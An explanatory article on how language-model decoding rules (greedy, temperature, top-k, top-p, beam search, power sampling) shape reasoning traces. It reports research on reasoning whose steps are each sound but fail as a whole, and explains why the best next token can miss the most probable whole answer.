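# Globally consistent and locally plausible reasoning in language models, and how decoding affects each

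## How does a language model turn probabilities into a chain of reasoning?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To produce an answer, a program uses a procedure called a decoding rule to pick one continuation, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning steps in the same way before they answer. Each step can therefore be a likely continuation of the text before it even when the reasoning as a whole contradicts the problem, misses the question or fails to support the answer. Changing the decoding rule can change whether the same model's reasoning is consistent as a whole.

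### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, often with the neighbouring space attached. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia). A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens.

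The network uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A token with a high probability is typical of what follows such a context in the training text, but it is not necessarily correct, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

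Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the context *So long and thanks for*. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. After *all* is added to the context, the model computes a new distribution, in which *the* has a probability of 0.77.

Single steps like these determine the probability of a whole text, through the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

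p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and the product is the sequence probability. When there is a prompt, every factor is also conditional on the prompt. So the continuation *all the* has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. If the model then gave *fish* a probability of 0.9, the continuation *all the fish* would come to about 0.30. A complete text needs one factor more, for the special token that marks the end, since it is the appearance of this token that stops the process and fixes the length.

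The factorisation matters because no model could store the probability of every possible text. By Aboulalaâ's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens. The network can find the probability of any one of them by computing only a hundred next-token distributions, one for each position.

### Decoding rules

The network's computation ends with the distribution. A decoding rule then settles which token goes into the text.

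Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but those tokens may not form the most probable text as a whole. In the example, it writes *all* and then *the*. It involves no random choice, so the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice it sometimes doesn't. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this to rounding. Computer chips round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can change from one run to the next, depending partly on which other users' requests the chips are handling. If a recipe reads "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives *eggs* a probability of 0.500 and *butter* 0.499, that slight difference can make *butter* the more probable word, and the rest of the text then continues from it.

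Ordinary sampling draws the next token at random, with the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart that lands at random on a line of length 1, on which each token occupies a piece as long as its probability. For the four tokens above, *all* covers the line from 0 to 0.44, *the* from 0.44 to 0.77, *your* from 0.77 to 0.92 and *that* the rest. A dart that lands at 0.61 gives *the*. The decoder draws again at every step, so by the chain rule, the chance of generating any complete text is exactly its sequence probability. In a thousand runs from *So long and thanks for*, about 440 would continue with *all*, and about 339 of those would continue with *the*.

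Temperature is a positive number, τ, that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The decoder divides every logit by τ and then applies the softmax as usual. This comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling:

new p(v) = p(v)^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of p(w)^(1/τ) over every token w in the vocabulary)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and the rule is ordinary sampling. When τ is below 1, the power is greater than 1, so likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely. This is low-temperature sampling. When τ is above 1, the distribution becomes flatter. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, but the probability of the top token approaches 1 as τ approaches 0, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0".

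The logits behind the four probabilities are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Dividing them by the temperature, τ = 0.5, gives 2.4, 1.8, 0.2 and −1.0. The exponentials of these are 11.02, 6.05, 1.22 and 0.37, which sum to 18.66, so the new probability of *all* is 11.02/18.66, or 0.59. The table shows the same four tokens under greedy decoding, ordinary sampling and three other temperatures. The sampling figures are from Jurafsky and Martin.

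| Next token | Logit | Greedy decoding | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | Ordinary sampling (τ = 1) | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At the ordinary sampling temperature of 1, *all* is about 1.35 times as likely as *the*. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to 1.82, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to the tenth power, about 20. The tokens' ranking by probability never changes. The decoder rescales the candidates' probabilities separately at each position, regardless of what might come after them.

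Temperature never removes a token. A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their small probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the implausible ones together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens before sampling. Joshi and colleagues credit the two common versions, top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020.

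Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the example keeps *all* at 0.57 and *the* at 0.43. A fixed k can be too large for some contexts and too small for others. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so a large k includes poor candidates. After "The story begins with", many continuations are reasonable, and the same k may exclude good ones. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens by adding them in order of probability, highest first, until their total reaches a threshold p. With p = 0.9, *all* and *the* total only 0.77, so the method also keeps *your*, which raises the total to 0.92. It drops *that* and rescales the remaining three to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

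Like greedy decoding, beam search involves no random draw, but it keeps several partial texts at once instead of one. With a beam width of five, the decoder extends each of five partial texts by every token in the vocabulary, computes each extended text's probability by the chain rule, and keeps the five most probable. At the end it returns the most probable text it has found. With a beam width of one, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, note that beam search finds more probable texts than greedy decoding but is not guaranteed to find the most probable one. They consider it well suited to tasks such as translation, where the length of the output is fairly predictable.

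Conversational systems no longer use beam search, according to Aboulalaâ. The norm in 2026 is to apply a temperature, then a top-p threshold, and sample from the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the temperature to 1.0 by default in their APIs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.95. Several leading models now reject non-default sampling settings, so their users cannot change the decoding rule.

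### Written reasoning

A trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Users first obtained traces by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps spelled out, which the model then imitated. Developers now train many models to produce traces without such examples.

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a problem about how many slices Albert eats if he finishes two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each. The steps in the trace are 2 × 16 = 32, 2 × 8 = 16, and 32 + 16 = 48, so the answer is 48. A language model generates a trace like this the same way it generates any other text. The network computes a probability distribution over the next token, the decoding rule selects a token, that token is added to the context, and the cycle repeats until the end token appears.

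Later steps depend on earlier ones because of that feedback. When the model reaches the final sum, the tokens *32* and *16* are already in the context, and the network computes its next probabilities from them as well as from the question. If the decoder had wrongly drawn *36* as the product of 2 and 16, the network would compute every later distribution from a context that contains 36. In the chain rule, the tokens to the right of the bar include both the user's text and the model's own output so far. Researchers call models that work this way autoregressive, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the irrevocable commitment to each token as their defining property.

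Each choice of token is final because a plain decoder has no operation for undoing it. Every entry in the vocabulary either adds text or ends it. As Diab (2026) observes in *Reviser*, an ordinary model can only add more text after a mistake. Beam search can drop one partial text in favour of another, but it does not edit either of them.

A language model can delete earlier tokens if it has been built to do so. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gives an autoregressive model a backspace action. Diab's model outputs a series of cursor actions (insert a token, move, delete, stop) instead of plain text, and a separate program applies them to the text. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) lets the decoder go back over a window of recent tokens and replace some of them. Text diffusion models start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. *Can You Detect the Difference?*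 (2025) explains that these models can change an early token in a later pass, but must process the entire text each time.

An ordinary model can still correct itself in what it writes next. After "2 × 16 = 36", it may write "wait, that should be 32", and the remaining steps can then build on 32. The wrong number stays in the text, though, so the context for every later token contains both the error and its correction.

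### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

Training changes the probabilities but not the generation loop. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, so the model may continue a request instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin show an early GPT model that received the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and responded, in English, that the small dog crossed the road.

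An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. They usually then train it on pairs of better and worse responses, which makes the better kind more probable.

A reasoning-trained model has also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training raises the probability of responses with correct answers.

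Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released models of each kind from a single family, along with the training data. Olmo 3 Base is the starting point for the other two. Olmo 3 Think writes an extended reasoning trace before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct skips the trace to save time in ordinary conversation.

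## What separates reasoning that is consistent throughout from reasoning that is plausible at each step?

One question in a public test set asks which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model receives the question along with short passages that contain the facts it needs. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, reproduce the trace that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote in response. In substance, it runs:

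1. Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck*.
2. Jewison was born in 1926.
3. Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give*.
4. Holofcener was born in 1960.
5. Jewison was born before Holofcener.

The model then gave its answer as *Please Give*.

The passages support all five steps, and the steps establish that the right answer is *Moonstruck*. The error comes after the last step, so checking each step against the passages would not reveal it.

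### Four properties of a response

People who call a model's reasoning good may have any of four properties in mind:

- The text is probable. The model gives it a high probability, either token by token, which makes each step locally plausible, or as a whole.
- The trace is locally sound. The evidence and the earlier steps support every step.
- The response is globally consistent or globally sufficient. It is consistent if its statements and its answer can all be true together with the whole story or problem. It is sufficient if the trace addresses the question and establishes the answer.
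- The answer is true.

The film response has a locally sound trace but a false answer. It is also inconsistent, because the answer contradicts step 5, and insufficient, because the trace establishes a different answer. All four properties describe a single response, so they don't cover whether separate responses agree with each other. Only local soundness concerns the model's probabilities, which are all that an ordinary decoding rule uses.

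### Local soundness, alignment and closure

Chu and colleagues study multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining several facts. They label each response for three properties, using 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The first is local soundness, L. Each step t gets a score ℓₜ of 1 if the supplied evidence and the preceding steps support it, and 0 otherwise. L is the product of these scores:

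L = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ

A single unsupported step therefore makes L equal to 0. The product includes only substantive steps, meaning those whose removal would take away a claim, an inference or a calculation, so headings and restatements of the question don't count.

Alignment, A, is 1 if the trace works towards what the question asks for, with the same entity, relation, constraints and type of answer. Closure, C, is 1 if the claims in the trace, taken as premises, establish the submitted answer. It is not enough that the trace and the answer don't contradict each other, and a fact that appears only in the evidence cannot fill a hole in the trace. Global sufficiency requires both:

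G = A × C

A response is in what the paper calls the local-global gap when L = 1 and G = 0, which can happen in three ways.

In path deviation, A = 0, as it would be for a trace that worked out which of the two films came out first. In incomplete reasoning, the trace addresses the right question but establishes neither the submitted answer nor the correct one, as when it stops after Jewison's year of birth. In answer decoupling, the trace establishes the correct answer but the model submits a different one, as happened with *Moonstruck*.

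Other researchers use similar categories. *CORA* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, counts a response as inconsistent if its reasoning implies a different answer or provides no substantive evidence for the one given. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) uses the term "reasoning reversal" for an answer that conflicts with the conclusion of the reasoning. Both definitions concern closure, the link between trace and answer, so a trace that correctly answered the wrong question could count as consistent under either.

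Closure assumes the claims in the trace are true, so a response can be sufficient without being consistent. Suppose the model had written that Holofcener was born in 1906 and then answered *Please Give*. The trace would address the question and establish the answer, giving G = 1, but it would contradict the passages. A response can also be consistent without being sufficient. If the trace had stopped after step 2 and the model had answered_*Moonstruck*, the response would be consistent with the passages but would not establish its answer.

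If a problem contains a contradiction, even a response with L = A = C = 1 can be inconsistent with the problem. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models on such problems. A typical prompt contains five rules (if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on up to X₅), an irrelevant rule, the fact that X₀ holds and the statement that X₂ is false. The model must then say whether X₅ is true. Each step from X₀ to X₅ follows from a rule, but the second step gives X₂, which contradicts another premise, so the benchmark counts "Indeterminate" as the right answer.

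On chains with a contradiction, six of the seven instruction-tuned models never answered "Indeterminate", and the seventh did so once in 320 trials. They usually answered "True". The nine reasoning-trained models did better, scoring from 7.5% to 72.5%. The prompt never told the models to choose "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. On chains without a contradiction, all seven instruction-tuned models scored 100%, even at 128 steps. But the right answer to all of these chains was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would also have scored 100%. The results are good evidence that the instruction-tuned models don't flag a contradiction unprompted, but much weaker evidence that they can follow 128 steps.

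### How often sound steps fail to support the answer

To measure the gap, Chu and colleagues sampled 1,300 questions from three multi-hop test sets. Two screeners kept only the 866 questions whose passages supported a single answer that matched the reference, so that flaws in the questions would not be counted as reasoning errors. Three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) each answered every question once, giving 2,598 responses.

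Two people labelled each response in stages. They judged the steps and the alignment before they saw the model's answer, and judged closure before they saw the reference answer. Another annotator then settled the 823 responses with disagreements or conflicting labels. The first two had agreed on whether a response showed the gap 97% of the time, but they would often agree by chance because more than nine in ten responses don't show it. Their agreement corrected for chance is 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

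| | Globally sufficient (G = 1) | Globally insufficient (G = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally sound (L = 1) | 1,914 | 145 | 2,059 |
| Locally unsound (L = 0) | 371 | 168 | 539 |
| Total | 2,285 | 313 | 2,598 |

Of the 313 globally insufficient responses, 145 (46.3%) were locally sound, so a perfect check of every step would have passed them. They consisted of 69 cases of answer decoupling, 51 of path deviation and 25 of incomplete reasoning, and they occurred with every model on every test set.

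The reverse mismatch was more than twice as common. In 371 responses, at least one step lacked support, but the trace still addressed the question and established the submitted answer. These arguments are coherent but start from, or pass through, a bad premise. Unsupported steps were therefore more common overall, with 539 cases against 145 for the gap.

In principle, a response that passes all three tests must be correct, because the evidence supports only one answer, and the study sent any apparent exception back for review. A response that fails a test may be correct or wrong. The annotators found 28 responses that were correct but globally insufficient, and 199 that were globally sufficient but wrong. The study's counts also imply that at least 187 of the 2,114 correct answers came with a trace containing an unsupported step.

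An unsupported step doesn't always damage the argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained a reasoning error and ended in a correct answer. The error left the answer without a valid argument in only two of them. In one of the two, the model had to count how many of a set of values lie below 14. Its argument for the count failed, but the values it had counted did lie below 14, so the count was correct and the answer alone could not reveal the error.

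Software that checks reasoning against evidence has the opposite weakness. Chu and colleagues tested three such verifiers, RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, which score how well a set of passages supports a model's claims. They ran the first two on a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so an outdated language model is unlikely to explain the results. They also built two judges that never see the evidence. The alignment judge estimates whether the trace addresses the question, and the closure judge estimates whether it establishes the submitted answer. For each method, they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the 1,914 fully reliable responses. The table gives the percentage of each kind of failure that each method then detected.

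| Method | All gap cases (145) | Path deviation (51) | Incomplete reasoning (25) | Answer decoupling (69) | Locally unsound (539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 40.8 |
| VeriScore | 9.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 39.5 |
| AlignScore | 6.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alignment judge | 42.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 17.4 | 51.8 |
| Closure judge | 42.8 | 13.7 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 13.7 |

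The evidence-checking verifiers detected at most 11.0% of the 145 gap cases, as one would expect from the film example, where the passages support every step. The two judges detected about four times as many, but each still missed more than half. The alignment judge was best at detecting path deviation, and the closure judge at detecting answer decoupling.

Chu and colleagues also tried to eliminate the gap through training. Their method, E-Closure, trains a model on pairs of examples in which an edit to the evidence, the question or the trace should change the next step, the whole trace or the answer. Average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 92.8%, and the steps became sounder. After training, 6.2% of responses were in the gap, up from 5.4%. This was still the lowest share among the four fine-tuning methods they compared. Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses raised the share to more than 10%.

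*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) draws a related distinction between coherence and validity in reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. The training made traces more coherent from step to step, which is necessary but not sufficient for a valid argument.

### Probable text

The diagnostic study used greedy decoding for all responses, yet 539 of the 2,598 traces contained an unsupported step. A step can be unsound even when every token in it is the one the model gave the highest probability. In the film example, five steps pointed to *Moonstruck*, but the model then gave a higher probability to the start of *Please Give*.

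Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so an unlucky draw also cannot explain the 145 gap cases. But the study used no other decoding rule on the same questions, so it shows that the gap exists without showing that greedy decoding causes it. Ordinary sampling might have produced more or fewer such responses.

Long stories show how probable text can be globally inconsistent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to search them for contradictions. In one story, a box of books bears a label in the grandmother's handwriting with the word "Donations" and the year 1983. Twelve paragraphs later, a character recalls that her grandmother gave the books away when she was in middle school, which was in the late 1970s. Either sentence would be perfectly natural by itself. A reader notices the problem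 only by comparing the two, and they can be far apart: contradictions about geography came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the fact they contradicted. (Stories about what characters believe pose the same difficulty over a much shorter distance.)

The best model in the comparison, GPT-5 with reasoning, made about one detected error per 90,000 words, and the worst made more than three per 10,000. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the errors planted in a separate set of stories.

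The probabilities did carry some information about these errors. Li and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They tested stories by two Qwen models and found that average entropy was higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole, by 12% for one model and 19% for the other, so the models were less certain where they went wrong. A program could use an average difference of that size to select passages to check, but not to establish that any particular sentence is a contradiction.

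The difference between probable and correct text is clearest when the correct answer is unusual. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the result is a common word such as *mariner* or a nonsense string such as *xcbrouw*, but GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the correct answer was as English text. When the correct answer is nonsense, a sound trace has to end in improbable text. The model may instead give a likelier word that does not follow from its trace, such as answering STAY when the letters in the trace spell STAZ.

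Training a model to reason reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeats the cipher test on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning-trained model. o1's accuracy was 92% on the most probable answers and 47% on the least probable.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared sequence probability with correctness across several model families and six test sets. Within a test set, responses with higher sequence probabilities were usually more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. These responses answered different questions, though, so the pattern may arise because a model gives higher probabilities to its answers on easier questions. Among responses to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently more accurate. This second comparison is more relevant to decoding, because a decoding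 rule chooses among possible responses to a single prompt.

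## Why does the best next token not lead to the best whole answer?

Suppose a model can give only four answers to a prompt, each two tokens long. A-x has a probability of 0.40, and B-x, B-y and B-z have 0.20 each. B is the more probable first token, with 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60 against 0.40 for A. Greedy decoding therefore picks B, and whichever token it adds next, the resulting answer is half as probable as A-x.

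*Reflection-Window Decoding* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when a model's probabilities are all exactly right, taking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable text of a given length. The 0.60 for B is the combined probability of three texts, and the decoder can write only one of them.

Tang and colleagues also show that when greedy decoding falls behind the best text, its top token at that point must have a fairly low probability. To match A-x, for example, a text that starts with B would need a second token with a probability of at least 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, but x, y and z have only 1/3 each. A low top probability is only a warning sign, because a model's probabilities are also spread out when several continuations are equally good.

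Sharpening whole texts makes A-x more likely than sharpening tokens does. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete text to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the sum of the results over all texts. At α = 2, the four texts have weights of 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.28, so A-x has a probability of 0.16/0.28, or 57.1%. Sampling at temperature τ = 0.5 also squares probabilities, but it squares those of the first tokens, 0.40 and 0.60. That gives A a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 30.8%.

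| Rule | Chance of starting with A, and so of writing A-x | Chance of each text that starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 20% |
| Low temperature, τ = 0.5 | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| Low temperature, τ = 0.25 | 16.5% | 27.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% for one text, 0% for the other two |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 84.2% | 5.3% |

Lowering the temperature makes A-x less likely, and raising the power makes it more likely. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates for a single token, but it can change the ranking of whole texts. At τ = 0.25, each text that starts with B is more likely to appear than A-x, although each has only half the probability of A-x under the model.

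Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, prove that as the temperature τ approaches zero, low-temperature sampling always gives the greedy text, while the power distribution at the matching power, 1/τ, always gives the most probable text. In the example, the greedy text starts with B, and the most probable text is A-x.

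### Why ordinary sampling is not short-sighted

It would be natural to blame token-by-token generation itself, but ordinary sampling also works one token at a time and has no such bias. The probability of a next token already includes everything that could follow it:

p(v) = the sum of p(v, f) over every future f

Here v is a candidate token, f is a complete continuation after it, and all probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The 0.60 for B is the sum over its three continuations. Since x has a probability of 1/3 after B, drawing B and then x gives B-x its full probability of 0.60 × 1/3, or 20%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that sampling token by token samples directly from the model's joint distribution over complete texts.

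The network never computes this sum. The equation follows from the chain rule for any probabilities the network gives, so ordinary sampling is exact only with respect to the model's own distribution. If the network gives too high a probability to an opening that has no good continuation, its distribution over complete texts contains the same mistake, and ordinary sampling reproduces it.

Exact sampling also doesn't always choose the best text. In the example, it produces something other than the most probable text 60% of the time. Developers lower the temperature to avoid unlikely choices, but this makes decoding short-sighted because it sharpens the probabilities at each step separately.

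### Sharpening tokens and sharpening texts

To compare the two methods, let τ = 1/α, so that both use the same power. Each gives a candidate token v a weight, then divides by the total weight of all the candidates. The weights are:

low temperature: (the sum of p(v, f) over every future f)^α

power distribution: the sum of p(v, f)^α over every future f

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's futures and then raises the sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises each future's probability to α before adding. A has a single future, so the order makes no difference, and at α = 2 its weight is 0.40² = 0.16 either way. For B, the low-temperature weight is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36, while the power-distribution weight is 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12. Low-temperature sampling therefore favors B, and the power distribution favors A.

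Karan and Du use this comparison to prove that low-temperature sampling does not draw from the power distribution, contrary to what they call a common misconception. They describe low temperature as favouring tokens with several improbable completions. More precisely, a token's low-temperature weight depends only on the total probability of its completions. B's weight would still be 0.36 if all of its 0.60 belonged to B-x, but B-x would then be the most probable text, and greedy decoding would find it.

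A second proof, in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), follows a whole text instead of one token. Low-temperature sampling divides by a new sum at every position, so the chance of writing a text is

p(text)^α ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of the powered probabilities of all candidates at position t. The power distribution divides p(text)^α by a single number, Z, which is the same for every text. The two agree only if the product of the Zₜ is also the same for every text.

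In the example at α = 2, Z₁ is 0.52 for all four texts. After A, only x is possible, so Z₂ is 1. After B, three tokens are possible, each with probability 1/3, so Z₂ is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. The chance of A-x is 0.16/(0.52 × 1), or 30.8%, and the chance of B-x is 0.04/(0.52 × 1/3), or 23.1%. Dividing by 1/3 triples the chance of every text that starts with B. The decoder does this to make the second token's probabilities add up to 1, which cancels the penalty that squaring put on B for splitting its probability among three continuations.

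The gap can be far larger. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, generalise the example. The token b is R times as probable as a, and a has one certain continuation while b has N equally likely ones. The chance of starting with a is then

low temperature: 1 ÷ (1 + R^α)

power distribution: 1 ÷ (1 + R^α/N^(α−1))

Setting R = 1.5 and N = 3 reproduces the figures for A. With R = 10, N = 10,000 and α = 2, about 1% of low-temperature samples start with a, compared with about 99% of samples from the power distribution. By choosing R and N, Zhou and colleagues can make the two distributions almost entirely disjoint, even for texts of two tokens.

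### The lookahead factor

The difference between the two methods comes down to a single number for each candidate token. The probability of a token together with one of its futures is p(v, f) = p(v) × p(f | v). Since p(v) is the same for every future, it can come out of the sum:

the sum of p(v, f)^α over every f = p(v)^α × (the sum of p(f | v)^α over every f)

p(v)^α is the low-temperature weight. The term in brackets is the lookahead factor, ζ(v), which corrects that weight for what comes after v. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the next-token probabilities of the power distribution take this form at every position. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) calls the factor the "twist".

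At α = 2, ζ(A) is 1² = 1, and ζ(B) is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3. The weights are 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 for A and 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 for B, as before. At α = 4, ζ(B) falls to 1/27.

The factor is at most 1, which it reaches when a token has one certain continuation. With N equally likely continuations, it is 1/N^(α−1), which shrinks as N grows. The factor is therefore larger when probability is concentrated on a few continuations than when it is spread over many. In the next table, B's probability stays at 0.60 and only what follows it changes.

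| Continuations after B | ζ(B) at α = 2 | Chance of starting with A, power distribution | Chance of starting with A, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, certain | 1 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Three, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.815 | 35.3% | 30.8% |
| Three, equally likely | 0.333 | 57.1% | 30.8% |
| Ten, equally likely | 0.1 | 81.6% | 30.8% |

The second and third rows both have three continuations but very different factors. The last column is the same in every row because low-temperature sampling has no term for the continuations.

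Splitting a probability among more continuations makes the factor smaller, because the powers of the parts add up to less than the power of the whole. Each extra continuation adds a term to the sum, but it also lowers the probability of others, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Some descriptions of the factor can obscure this. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) explains it as how much "power-weighted continuation mass remains reachable" after a choice, which might suggest that a token with many continuations scores well.

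Ji and colleagues say the factor reflects the average quality of what follows, where quality means probability. At α = 2, the factor is exactly the average probability of a continuation drawn by ordinary sampling. It is also the chance that two such draws give the same continuation, which is 1 after A and 1/3 after B.

A moderate power does not always favour the first token of the most probable text. If B had only two futures, with probability 0.30 each, A-x would still be the most probable text at 0.40. But at α = 2, B's weight would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, against 0.16 for A. At α = 4, A would be ahead, with a weight of 0.026 against 0.016 for B. The power distribution approaches the single most probable text only as the power increases.

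The correction may also make little or no difference. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) points out that low-temperature sampling matches the power distribution's next-token choice when the factor is the same for every next token. This is always true for the last token, since nothing follows it. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which both methods favour the same first token. The other token has uncertain continuations, and answers that begin with it get 30.8% of the probability under low-temperature sampling at τ = 0.5 and 21.3% under the power distribution at α = 2.

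The factor has one term for every possible continuation, so it can't be computed exactly for real texts. Algorithms that target the power distribution have to approximate it.

### Guessing where planning is needed

An early token can commit a model to a whole line of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a proof, where the model may choose between induction and contradiction near the start, and most of the later tokens carry out that choice. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution should therefore help with reasoning, because it gives less weight to openings that look likely but lead only to improbable texts.

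Ji and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy model that has to work out 2 + 2. The model begins with PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN it always writes CALC, for a calculation, and then gives the answer 4 with probability 0.95 and 5 with probability 0.05. After GUESS it goes straight to an answer, which is 4 with probability 0.55 and 5 with probability 0.45. There are four possible texts:

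- PLAN, CALC, 4: 0.38
- PLAN, CALC, 5: 0.02
- GUESS, 4: 0.33
- GUESS, 5: 0.27

The most probable complete text is the one that plans and gets the right answer, but GUESS is the more probable first token, so a low temperature makes guessing more common. At τ = 0.25, the chance of GUESS rises from 60% to 83.5%. The power distribution at α = 4 makes PLAN more likely than GUESS, because the probability after PLAN is more concentrated on one continuation. The lookahead factor is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 for PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 for GUESS.

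The four probabilities also determine how often each rule gives the right answer.

| Rule | Starts with PLAN | Answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 71% |
| Low temperature, τ = 0.25 | 16.5% | 74% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 54.8% | 86% |

Decoding can make planning less common without making answers less accurate. The low temperature cuts planning by more than half but raises accuracy slightly, because it also makes the model more likely to choose 4 when it guesses. Under greedy decoding, the model never plans but is always right, since 4 is the likelier guess. The trace contains no calculation to support that answer, yet greedy decoding would rank first on a test that scored only answers. Of the three alternatives to ordinary sampling, only the power distribution makes planned answers more common.

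Ji and colleagues chose the example's numbers to show how a low temperature can amplify a shortcut. The numbers are not evidence of how often a real model's most likely opening is a guess, or how often planning leads to a more concentrated set of futures.

### Local normalisation

Temperature sampling rescales token probabilities at every position, and so do top-k and top-p sampling after they remove unlikely tokens. This is called local normalisation. Global normalisation instead rescales once, over all the complete texts that remain. For temperature, the globally normalised version is the power distribution.

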